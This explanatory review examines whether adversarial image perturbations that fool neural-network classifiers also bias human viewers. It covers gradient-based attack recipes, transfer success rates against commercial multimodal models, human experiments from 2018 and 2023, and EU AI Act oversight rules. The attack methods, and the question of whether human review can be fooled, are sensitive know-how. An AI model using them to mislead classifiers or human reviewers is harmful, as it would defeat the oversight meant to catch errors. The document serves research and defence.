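# Do humans share the adversarial vulnerabilities of the models they are meant to check?

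## What would it mean for people to share a model's adversarial weaknesses?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, misclassify it. Photographs are the best-studied case. An attacker computes a faint pattern, called a perturbation, and adds it to a photograph that a neural network had labelled correctly. The network then labels the photograph wrongly, though to a person it usually looks unchanged. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to make such images in 2013. Nobody has found a complete defence since.

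People don't seem to be misled by these images, so having a person check the network's answers is an obvious safeguard. It is a weaker one if the images that mislead the network also mislead the person. Most of the experiments testing whether they do date from 2018 to 2024 and used the image classifiers of those years.

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. The researchers then added a perturbation too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Even when the perturbation is magnified until it is visible, it has no structure that a person would connect with gibbons.

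Many definitions of an adversarial example assume that it does not fool people. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as an input that causes a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human", and NIST likewise describes images that people still assign to the original class. Under these definitions, people cannot share the weakness, so there is nothing to test. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject this restriction and require only that the example cause a mistake, even if the change is visible or people make the same mistake. They took the label people gave to the clean photograph as the correct answer, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows. Other researchers dispute that assumption for some images.

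### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. The classifier uses these values to calculate a probability for every class. Anyone who has the network's internal weights can differentiate this calculation to learn whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the probability of a given class, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. An attacker uses it to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas engineers training a network use gradients to adjust the weights.

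In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. The recipe behind the panda, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the correct label)

The loss is a score that rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The attack changes every value in the image by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and solves this problem:

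minimise −log P(target | image + perturbation), keeping every value of the perturbation between −ε and +ε

−log P is about 4.6 when the network gives the target a probability of 1% and about 0.1 when it gives 90%, so lowering −log P raises the target's probability. Attackers usually do this in many small steps. They compute the gradient, shift each value slightly in the direction that lowers −log P, pull back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued from experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this loop, called projected gradient descent, is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone.

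Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can do so much with a simplified linear network that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves up or down by ε to match the sign of its weight, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Although ε is tiny, the shift can be large because n is 150,528. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With weights of equal size, it typically shifts the total by only ε × m × √n, about 388 times less. Real networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough to linear for the small changes to add up.

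*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a more recent, geometric explanation. It studies the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For small images with 3,072 values, a standard model's set for a class such as "cat" extends in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any image lies close to it. If human categories are as narrow as the sets of photographs, far fewer images should lie close to them. This last step is an inference, though, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes collections of photographs, not everything a person would accept as a cat.

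### How large the change is

The limit ε is an L∞ limit, which means it caps the change to any single value. An L2 limit instead caps the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table shows what three values of ε allow in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| ε (L∞ limit) | Share of the 0–255 scale | Where a value of 128 can end up | L2 length if every value moves by ε |
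|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 126 to 130 | 776 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 112 to 144 | 6,208 |
| 32 | 12.5% | 96 to 160 | 12,415 |

Under an L∞ limit of 2, an attacker can change every value in the picture by up to two levels. An L2 limit of 776 would allow that too, but it would also allow the attacker to change only nine values, each from one end of the scale to the other. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the L∞ limit as a fraction, so 8/255 is the same limit as ε = 8.

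The human experiments span this range. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used values from ε = 2 to ε = 16 when people could look for as long as they liked, and ε = 32 when the images were flashed briefly. Elsayed and colleagues also used ε = 32 for most of their images. They chose it to be visible on the screen but too weak to change the answer of someone with unlimited time.

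### Robust models and transfer

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over weights of the average, over training images, of [ max over perturbations within ε of the loss ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even on these perturbed images. The worst perturbations change with the weights, so the attack has to run again in every round. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only on ordinary images is called a standard model.

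Robust models withstand more attacks than standard ones, but they still make mistakes under attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard model that classified about 95% of clean images correctly, but none under attack at ε = 8. The robust model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% correctly in 2017 under their strongest attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% using 300 million synthetic training images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). NIST notes that adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

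An attacker does not always need the weights of the target system, because adversarial examples often transfer to systems that were not used to make them. Attackers can encourage this by optimising one perturbation against several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks, then tested their images on two others they had held back. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the class and the condition. When the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, fewer than 1.5% of the answers changed. The amount of noise was the same, so the effect must come from how the perturbation lines up with the image.

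Attacks still transfer to newer systems. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% against ten leading commercial models that take both images and text. For six of those models, the success rate was 47.7% at a perturbation size of ε = 8 and 81.4% at ε = 16. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a different method averaged 66.7% against five models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6).

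People are harder to attack than models because nobody can compute a gradient through a person. The calculation needs every weight between the pixels and the answer, and no one has those for a brain. With a closed model, an attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the outputs. This works poorly on people. Testing each of an image's 150,528 colour values once, at two seconds a judgement, would take about 84 hours for a single step of the attack, and changing one value by two levels would not change anyone's answer. More efficient methods need fewer judgements, but human answers are noisy and the shifts are small.

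Experimenters compute perturbations on networks and then show the images to people. These are transfer tests, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If people's answers shift toward the attacker's target, the perturbation has affected human vision. If they don't, people may resist such perturbations in general, or there may be perturbations that work on people but can't be found using that network. Elsayed and colleagues raised the second possibility, noting that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to perturbations that no current network would help anyone find.

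Showing that an adversarial image fools many models is no substitute for testing it on people. *SCOOTER* (2025) counted how many of four additional models each adversarial image misled, compared that count with how unaltered the image looked to human raters, and found the two "largely orthogonal". But the ratings only measure whether people notice a change. A person can notice a perturbation without being influenced by it, or miss it and still lean toward the attacker's answer.

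### Four things that sharing a weakness can mean

Salvatore and colleagues write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Veerabadran and colleagues report that such perturbations push human choices in the same direction as a network's. Both statements may be true despite the apparent contradiction, because "sharing a weakness" can mean at least four different things.

In the least demanding sense, people share a model's adversarial weaknesses if both they and the model make more errors on the same perturbed photographs than on the clean ones. Almost any damage to a picture could produce this result, including damage unrelated to why the model failed. A convincing test therefore needs a control image with just as much noise but without the adversarial pattern, such as the same photograph with the perturbation flipped.

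A stronger claim is that people and models move toward the same wrong answer. It implies that if an attacker has perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane so that a network calls it a dog, people will also find it slightly more dog-like than cat-like. Only a targeted attack can settle whether this happens, and the choice of answers offered to participants matters too. Most of these experiments use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of a few given answers, so that small leanings become measurable. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that when the only options are the true class and the target, a person who merely finds the picture less clear will also pick the target more often.

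A perturbation can shift people's and a network's responses in the same direction but by very different amounts. For example, it might raise a network's probability for "cat" from 1% to 95%, but raise the share of people who choose "cat" in a forced choice only from 50% to 54%. An experiment with enough participants would detect both shifts, even though the network changed its answer and most people didn't. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that under ordinary viewing the object in the photograph dominates human responses, while the perturbation dominates the network's.

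Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, then showed masking patterns that cut off further visual processing. With so little time, people make enough errors for a small influence from the altered image to be detectable. A reviewer at work can usually look again, zoom in, or answer "neither", but may also be tired, have hundreds of images to get through, and have the network's label on the screen.

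For anyone relying on human review, the strength of the effect and the viewing conditions matter most. Scientists can learn something about vision from a slight bias that appears only when people must choose between two wrong answers, but such a bias should rarely change a reviewer's verdict. If adversarial images strongly biased reviewers toward the network's error under the conditions in which they work, human review would fail on the images an attacker had prepared.

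Some laws are written on the assumption that human checks will work. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

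None of this applies yet. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The two people who verify a face match must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article does not set a test for whether an image that misled the system would also sway them, although the value of a second checker depends on whether the two tend to err on the same cases.

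## Do perturbations made for models mislead people who see an image briefly?

These perturbations do mislead people, but only slightly. Most of the evidence comes from a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each. Participants made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs than on the clean ones. When neither of the available answers was right, they favored the one the attack targeted.

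The experiment favoured the attacker because the perturbations were visible and people had so little time to view the images. Its result is good evidence that human vision responds to something in the perturbations, but weak evidence about how often such images would mislead a reviewer.

### Making images that might work on people

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, many of them too specific for most people, such as the 120 for breeds of dog. The researchers grouped the labels into everyday categories and calculated a network's probability for "dog" by adding its probabilities for all the breeds. They used three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They left out photographs whose category could be guessed from colour alone, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

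All ten networks belonged to the Inception and ResNet families, which were standard image classifiers at the time. To attack them together, the researchers combined their probabilities for the target category with a geometric mean:

combined probability ∝ (P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₀)^(1/10)

An ordinary average can stay high when nine networks give the target a high probability and the tenth gives it almost none. In the product, one tiny probability makes the whole result small, so the perturbation has to work on all ten networks. For the main comparison, the researchers kept only the images that fooled all ten.

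They also tried to make the networks see more as an eye does. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, whereas a network receives every pixel at full resolution. An attack on an ordinary network might therefore put much of its signal into fine detail near the edge of the picture, where a person looking at the middle would miss it. The researchers placed a blurring layer in front of each network to prevent this. For every point in the picture, the layer calculates how far that point lies from the centre of gaze:

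angle = arctan(distance from the picture's centre / distance from the viewer to the screen)

It then removes any detail too fine for the eye to resolve at that angle, according to measurements from macaque monkeys. The picture was 15.24 cm wide and the viewer sat 61 cm away, so the left and right edges were about 7° from the centre. Because gradients can pass through the blur, the attack could account for it when adjusting the pixels.

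It is unclear how much the layer helped. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated its value with one photograph of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they left the layer out of the attack. Veerabadran and colleagues later used the same kind of layer and could not detect a reliably strong benefit.

### What the four conditions rule out

Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. A photograph replaced it for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks of random high-contrast patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each. The participant had until a little over two seconds after the last mask to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

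Some of the photographs were clean and served as a baseline, since people make some mistakes simply because they see a picture so briefly. Others carried a perturbation of size ε = 32 that made the networks choose the other category in the pair, such as labelling a cat as a dog. If people made more mistakes on these, the added noise alone might be the reason.

The flipped condition tests that explanation, because an upside-down perturbation is just as noisy but no longer lines up with the picture. The two held-back networks correctly classified 96% to 100% of the clean photographs, 85% to 95% of those with the flipped perturbation, and 6% to 17% of those with the upright one.

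People might do worse on perturbed images than on flipped ones, and choose "dog" for a cat, only because the perturbation makes the cat less clear. The researchers tested for this with what they called "false" images, where neither available answer was right. For example, they might show an aeroplane to someone who could answer only "cat" or "dog". They perturbed half of these images toward "cat" and half toward "dog". The perturbations were slightly stronger, at ε = 40, and had to fool only seven of the ten networks. Someone who saw only a damaged aeroplane would pick the attacker's target half the time, even if they generally preferred one answer. A higher rate means the perturbation influenced which wrong answer they chose.

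One reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked whether participants had simply pressed the wrong button, since the researchers had assigned the two answers to the buttons at random for each session. Participants did have labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Such mistakes should also be equally common in every condition, so they would hide a difference more easily than create one.

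### What people answered

On the false images, people chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage.

When the right answer was available, most participants did worse on perturbed images than on either kind of control.

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean images | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped images |
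|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with flipped images matters more, but these counts alone are not very convincing. If flipping the perturbation made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 of 35 about one time in six, and one at least as uneven as 23 of 32 about one time in fifty. The result was clearer when the researchers averaged over all the trials, with a highly significant difference for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) and a borderline one for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The three groups are also not independent samples, because the same 38 people supplied all 91 sets of answers.

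Veerabadran and colleagues later calculated from these data that people's error rate, averaged over the three pairs, was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on perturbed images than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval). For the two held-back networks, the difference was between 72 and 89 points, depending on the network and the pair. People and networks made errors on the same images, but the attack raised the networks' error rate roughly ten times as much.

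Elsayed and colleagues divided the answers to the false images into thirds by speed and found a significant bias toward the target among quick answers but not among slow ones. The photograph disappeared after 63 or 71 milliseconds on every trial, so people who answered slowly had not seen it for longer, and they had not necessarily corrected a first impression. The researchers' explanation is that a perturbation that works well makes people more confident, and confident people answer faster. People may also have been slow on the trials where they had seen too little and had to guess, which would pull the rate of target answers toward 50%. Each third also contains fewer answers than the whole, so a small bias among the slow ones could have gone undetected.

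When one of the buttons was correct, by contrast, people tended to answer more slowly on perturbed images than on clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that features of the true category were competing with features of the target. On a false image, neither button matches the object, so the perturbation has less competition.

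### Why a short exposure might matter

The networks in this experiment were feedforward, which means that each layer passes its results only to later layers. Human vision begins in a similar way, as signals from the eye travel through a series of brain areas that respond to increasingly complex patterns. But later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and cells within an area influence their neighbours. If this extra processing protects people from adversarial images, cutting it short should make them easier to mislead.

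The first pass through the visual system is fast. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, cite scalp recordings that reveal whether a picture contains an animal about 150 milliseconds after it appears, even if it is shown for only 20 milliseconds. The brain evidently keeps processing a picture after it disappears, so a short display does not prevent feedback by itself. Masks are used to disrupt that feedback. They send new signals along the same path, so the earlier areas are already responding to the mask by the time later areas send anything back. *Beyond core object recognition* describes this timeline for a picture shown for 34 milliseconds, with the mask disrupting the information that returns from higher to lower visual areas.

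People seem to need little more than the first pass of visual processing to recognize most ordinary photographs. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026), 25 people sorted masked pictures into ten categories of everyday objects. They were right 86% of the time when the pictures were shown for 50 milliseconds and 92% of the time at 200 milliseconds, a duration at which the researchers think vision is still mainly feedforward.

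Elsayed and colleagues believed that their images no longer fooled people who could take their time, and they offered two possible explanations. Feedback and sideways connections may make human vision fundamentally more robust, in which case engineers might build better networks by copying them. Or unhurried people may have weaknesses of their own that feedforward networks can't reveal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under the first, having enough time gives a human reviewer lasting protection, but under the second, the protection lasts only until someone builds a network similar enough to human vision to be used to attack it.

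Viewing time may matter for a reason other than feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the short display as a way to weaken the object's influence. Someone with more time gathers more evidence that the cat is a cat, and can move their eyes around the picture. This alone could overwhelm a small push toward "dog", even if feedback did nothing special to resist it.

Klein and colleagues tested the related idea that human errors most resemble those of networks when people have time only for a first pass of visual processing. They showed people masked photographs for 8 to 267 milliseconds, required an answer within 800 milliseconds in the main experiment, and compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap in errors never rose above 0.4, the level known from earlier work with longer displays, and the expected peak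 at short exposures did not appear. The photographs were noisy or blurred, not adversarial, so the result does not contradict the 2018 experiment, but it makes it harder to argue that people process a brief, masked image much as a feedforward network would.

### Weak points in the design

Elsayed and colleagues did not properly compare hurried and unhurried viewers. They varied exposure time only between 63 and 71 milliseconds, and one of their reviewers asked what would happen with more time or less. To support the claim that people with unlimited time are not fooled, they mostly invited readers to look at the pictures for themselves.

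The researchers did collect some answers for the spider featured in the paper, which they had perturbed toward "snake". Four of the six people who saw the perturbed version briefly called it a snake, as did one of the four who saw the clean version briefly. None of the 13 people who answered an email survey, and could look for as long as they liked, called the perturbed version a snake. The contrast is striking, but it comes from very few viewers and one image that the researchers had picked out. Their slides also show a dog that all seven viewers called a cat when it was perturbed, compared with two of seven when it was clean and one of six when the perturbation was flipped. With hundreds of photographs and a handful of viewers for each, some would show large differences by chance.

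The choice of categories may also have helped the attack. Another reviewer asked whether the result could be explained by cats and dogs looking alike in a quick glimpse. That can't easily explain the result for the false images, which started from unrelated categories such as aeroplanes. But participants still had to choose between two similar answers, and a small perturbation is more likely to affect the choice when neither answer has a clear advantage. Three pairs of categories are too few to tell whether the effect depends on how similar the answers are.

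Veerabadran and colleagues identified a problem with the flipped control. A perturbation aligned with the picture may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while its upside-down copy covers something less important. People would then make more mistakes on the perturbed image without seeing anything dog-like in it. The researchers concede that this could explain some of the effect, because people also made slightly more errors on perturbed images in an untimed version of the cat and dog task (13.5% against 8.9%).

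That objection applies less to the false images, since hiding part of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat. But for these images, neither of the answers people could choose was right. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations can steer a choice between two wrong answers. It also shows that they cause extra mistakes when the right answer is available, but not that the steering causes those mistakes.

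Real reviewers also work under very different conditions. Klein and colleagues give 200 milliseconds as a lower bound for how long the eyes typically rest on one spot before moving. Participants in the 2018 experiment saw each image for about a third of that time, followed by a burst of masks. Even a reviewer who rushes through images at one a second sees each for about 15 times as long as those participants did.

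### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent group appears to have replicated the 2018 experiment. The first experiment reported by Veerabadran and colleagues in 2023 is a reanalysis of it. The task, the conclusion and the 38 participants are the same, as are the group sizes of 35, 24 and 32, and the paper's data availability note says that the 2018 paper originally presented the experiment. The reanalysis describes the original data more precisely, with an estimate of 4 to 9 percentage points, but adds no participants. All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 one, so even its new experiments are not an independent check.

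The closest outside test dates from 2023 and used different images. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that, for perturbations made with robust models, people's error rates changed little between exposures of 17 and 800 milliseconds. This makes it doubtful that adversarial images in general need a short exposure to affect people, but the weaker effect of perturbations made on standard models may still depend on one. Testing that would require showing the 2018 images to new participants, with the same masks, at exposures from 63 milliseconds to several seconds.

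## Does the effect remain when people can look as long as they like?

A small bias remains, even when the perturbation is too faint for most people to notice. Veerabadran and colleagues found it in four online experiments published in 2023. Each had almost 400 participants, who could take as long as they liked to compare two altered copies of the same picture. People asked to name the object in a single altered picture were rarely wrong.

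### Comparing two copies of one picture

Someone who can study a photograph of an omelette for as long as they like will say it shows an omelette, even if an attacker has added a faint perturbation. The researchers therefore showed participants two copies of the photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key. The omelette itself doesn't make either copy look more like a cat, so someone unaffected by the perturbations would have a 50% chance of picking the copy that networks rate as more cat-like.

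The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks at once, with limits of ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants used their own computers, so their screens and viewing distances varied. To allow for this, the attack randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at every step, so the perturbation had to work under many views. A perturbation that still works when the picture shrinks to half its size can't depend on the finest detail, which may be part of why it affects people.

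Experiment 1 was the reanalysis of the 2018 data. In Experiment 2, participants were asked the most natural version of the question, such as which of two perturbed copies of a cat picture looked more like a cat. One perturbation made the networks more confident that the picture showed a cat, and the other made them less confident. Participants tended to pick the copy that the networks were more confident about. But a perturbation can make a cat less cat-like just by blurring it, and people would notice that without sharing any weakness with the networks.

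Experiment 3 avoided this problem by starting from a photograph of something else, such as an omelette, because sharpening an omelette does not make it look like a cat. One copy carried a perturbation toward "cat" and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right, so both contained the same amount of noise. The noise could still be more visible in one copy, and a person who couldn't tell which omelette was more cat-like might pick the odder-looking one. In a separate control, the researchers found that the copy perturbed toward the target did look more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.

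The design of Experiment 4 controlled for distortion. One copy was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. A person who always chose the sharper copy, or the odder one, would agree with the networks on only one of the two questions and score 50% overall. Participants scored above 50%, so their choices must have depended on the question.

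This design relies on a strange question, which participants may have interpreted in different ways. The choice of targets also limits the conclusion. All four pairs combined an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. People could have scored above 50% by sensing something rounded or furry in one copy and something straight-edged in the other, without sensing anything specific to cats, for example. The 2018 experiment did compare cats with dogs, but only with brief displays and much stronger perturbations.

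### How strong the bias is

For each experiment, the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the average bias across the four perturbation sizes. The last column compares people with a network that the researchers had not used to make the images.

| Experiment | What the two copies carried | Participants | Bias above 50% | Rank correlation with the unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perturbations toward and away from the photograph's own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.13 |
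| 3 | A perturbation toward a wrong class, and its mirror image | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.29 |
| 4 | Perturbations toward two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Each person made 96 comparisons, not counting a few easy ones that checked whether they were paying attention. Someone with a 6-point bias would choose the copy the networks favoured about 54 times instead of 48.

The bias grew with ε but was already measurable at ε = 2. At this size, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, while the unseen network favoured it on 85.3%. Chance would give 50%, so the network's bias was about 18 times as large as people's.

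Inattention explains little of this gap. People who ignore the pictures choose at random, which pulls the average toward 50%. But even if participants had guessed on half of all trials, an overall rate of 52% would mean a rate of only 54% on the other half.

The unseen network was also poor at predicting which pictures would sway people most. When pairs were ranked by the strength of the bias, the highest of the three rank correlations between people and the network was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because each pair received few answers. The published statistics imply 1,536 pairs in each experiment, or about 25 answers per pair. At that number, chance alone typically moves a pair's score by about 10 points, more than the average bias.

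Elsayed and Mozer (2024), who both worked on the experiments, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants usually felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They suggest that the brain registers a hint of cat too weak to reach awareness. If they are right, a reviewer can't correct for the bias by introspection, and asking how confident the reviewer feels would not reveal it.

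The best available guide to how visible the perturbations were is a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. People did poorly at ε = 1 and ε = 2, spotted most perturbations at ε = 4, and spotted more than 80% at ε = 8. The 2023 experiments used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most participants in those experiments could not see the perturbations at ε = 2 and could see them at ε = 16.

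Redgrave and Czajka conclude that faint perturbations are riskier than stronger ones when a human operator oversees the model, because the operator could spot the stronger ones. That is true if the operator only has to raise an alarm, but a perturbation may still affect people who notice it. In the paired experiments, the bias was larger at the perturbation sizes people notice more easily, although nobody had asked the participants to discount anything that looked suspicious.

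Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, tried the comparison on an audience in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. At ε = 2, Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50% more people raised a hand for the copy perturbed toward "cat" than for the copy perturbed toward "truck". That is a split of about 60 to 40, much more uneven than the 52% in the experiment. But the talk tested only one pair, the split was estimated by eye, and people in an audience can see each other's hands.

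### When people name what they see

A reviewer usually has to decide what a picture shows, not which of two copies looks more like something else. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. The researchers take this as evidence that the perturbations did not change what the pictures appeared to show.

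With stronger perturbations, some of the effect remained even when people had unlimited time. The researchers ran an untimed version of the 2018 cat and dog task with 50 online participants, using the original perturbation size of ε = 32. People gave the wrong answer for 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had not expected the effect to remain without a time limit.

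These mistakes may not have had the same cause as the networks' mistakes. As in the timed experiment, the perturbation may have hidden part of the animal and left people guessing between the two answers. The 8.9% error rate on the controls is also high for telling cats from dogs without a time limit. Some participants may have been careless, or noise of this strength may make the task harder even when it isn't aligned with the picture.

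For someone who relies on human review, the 4.6 extra errors per hundred images are more worrying than the 52%, because they are wrong answers to the question a reviewer faces. But they appeared with perturbations twice the size of the largest in the paired experiments, and a reviewer who knew what to look for would probably notice a perturbation that large.

### Why people and networks might respond to the same patterns

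Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to the higher-order statistics of natural images. First-order statistics describe the brightness of individual pixels, and second-order statistics describe how the brightness of two pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics describe how three or more pixels vary together, as they do when bright points line up along the edge of an object.

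There are independent reasons to think that human vision is tuned to such regularities. According to Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013), in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, a key hypothesis of sensory neuroscience is that the senses adapt to regularities in their input and so build in knowledge of the outside world. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* reports that people's sensitivity to second-, third- and fourth-order statistics closely matches how much those statistics vary across natural images, with greater sensitivity to those that vary more. The mismatch was no greater than the differences between people.

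Networks learn from photographs, so they may pick up many of the same regularities as human vision. On this account, perturbing a photo of an omelette toward "cat" adds faint traces of patterns that tend to accompany cats in photos. Networks respond strongly to these patterns, and human vision responds weakly to some of them.

Alternatively, people and networks may share weaknesses because they are built alike. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond only to small patches, and later layers combine the results. Research on the visual system inspired this design. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others from the start. Engineers developed that design for language, and nothing in the visual system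 works on the whole image in this way.

The researchers trained both kinds of network on the same data to almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%), then repeated Experiment 4 with about 380 people. Participants chose the predicted copy 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above chance, and the difference was not statistically significant. If brain-like wiring were the main cause, perturbations from the convolutional networks should have influenced people more.

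Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two copies of a photograph, one made with each kind of network and both perturbed toward the same class at ε = 16, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention copy 10 to 13 points more often than chance. Its perturbations contained more edges, often along edges already in the photograph. People tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16). Self-attention networks also rely somewhat more on shape, which the researchers think brings them closer to human vision.

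Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing, because both copies had the same target. A participant who chose the copy with more visible structure would have favoured the self-attention network's images, whatever the question was. The researchers checked that the two sets of images did not differ in brightness or contrast, but this does not rule out a preference for visible edges.

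These comparisons are evidence against similar wiring as the main explanation, but they do not confirm the statistical explanation. The two kinds of network also had the same labels and the same task, and either the labels or the task could have produced sensitivities that people share. Testing the statistical explanation directly would require identifying which statistics a perturbation changes, changing only those, and checking whether people's choices shift.

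A more concrete possibility is that the perturbations contain faint pictures. Menn, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). They attacked each of 200 photographs ten times on each of 270 networks, with slightly different random noise each time, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Averaging cancels patterns peculiar to one network and keeps those that many networks share. People who saw only the averaged perturbations, scaled up to make them visible, named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing among the 20 possible answers.

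These attacks were untargeted, and the perturbations contained a kind of negative of the original object, which fades the object when added to the photograph. In targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues more often saw features of the target class. Six networks are far fewer than 270, but a perturbation that has to work on all six may contain weaker versions of those features, so people who lean toward "cat" may be responding to barely visible parts of a cat.

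Training networks on photographs does not seem to be enough to make them sensitive to the same perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used various networks to predict people's brain activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The standard models predicted it about equally well, yet small perturbations that changed one model's predictions often had little effect on another's. If each network's sensitivities are largely its own, attacking several networks at once may isolate the sensitivities that people share. The study compared models with one another and did not test whether the perturbations changed human brain activity.

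### Would more reviewers remove the bias?

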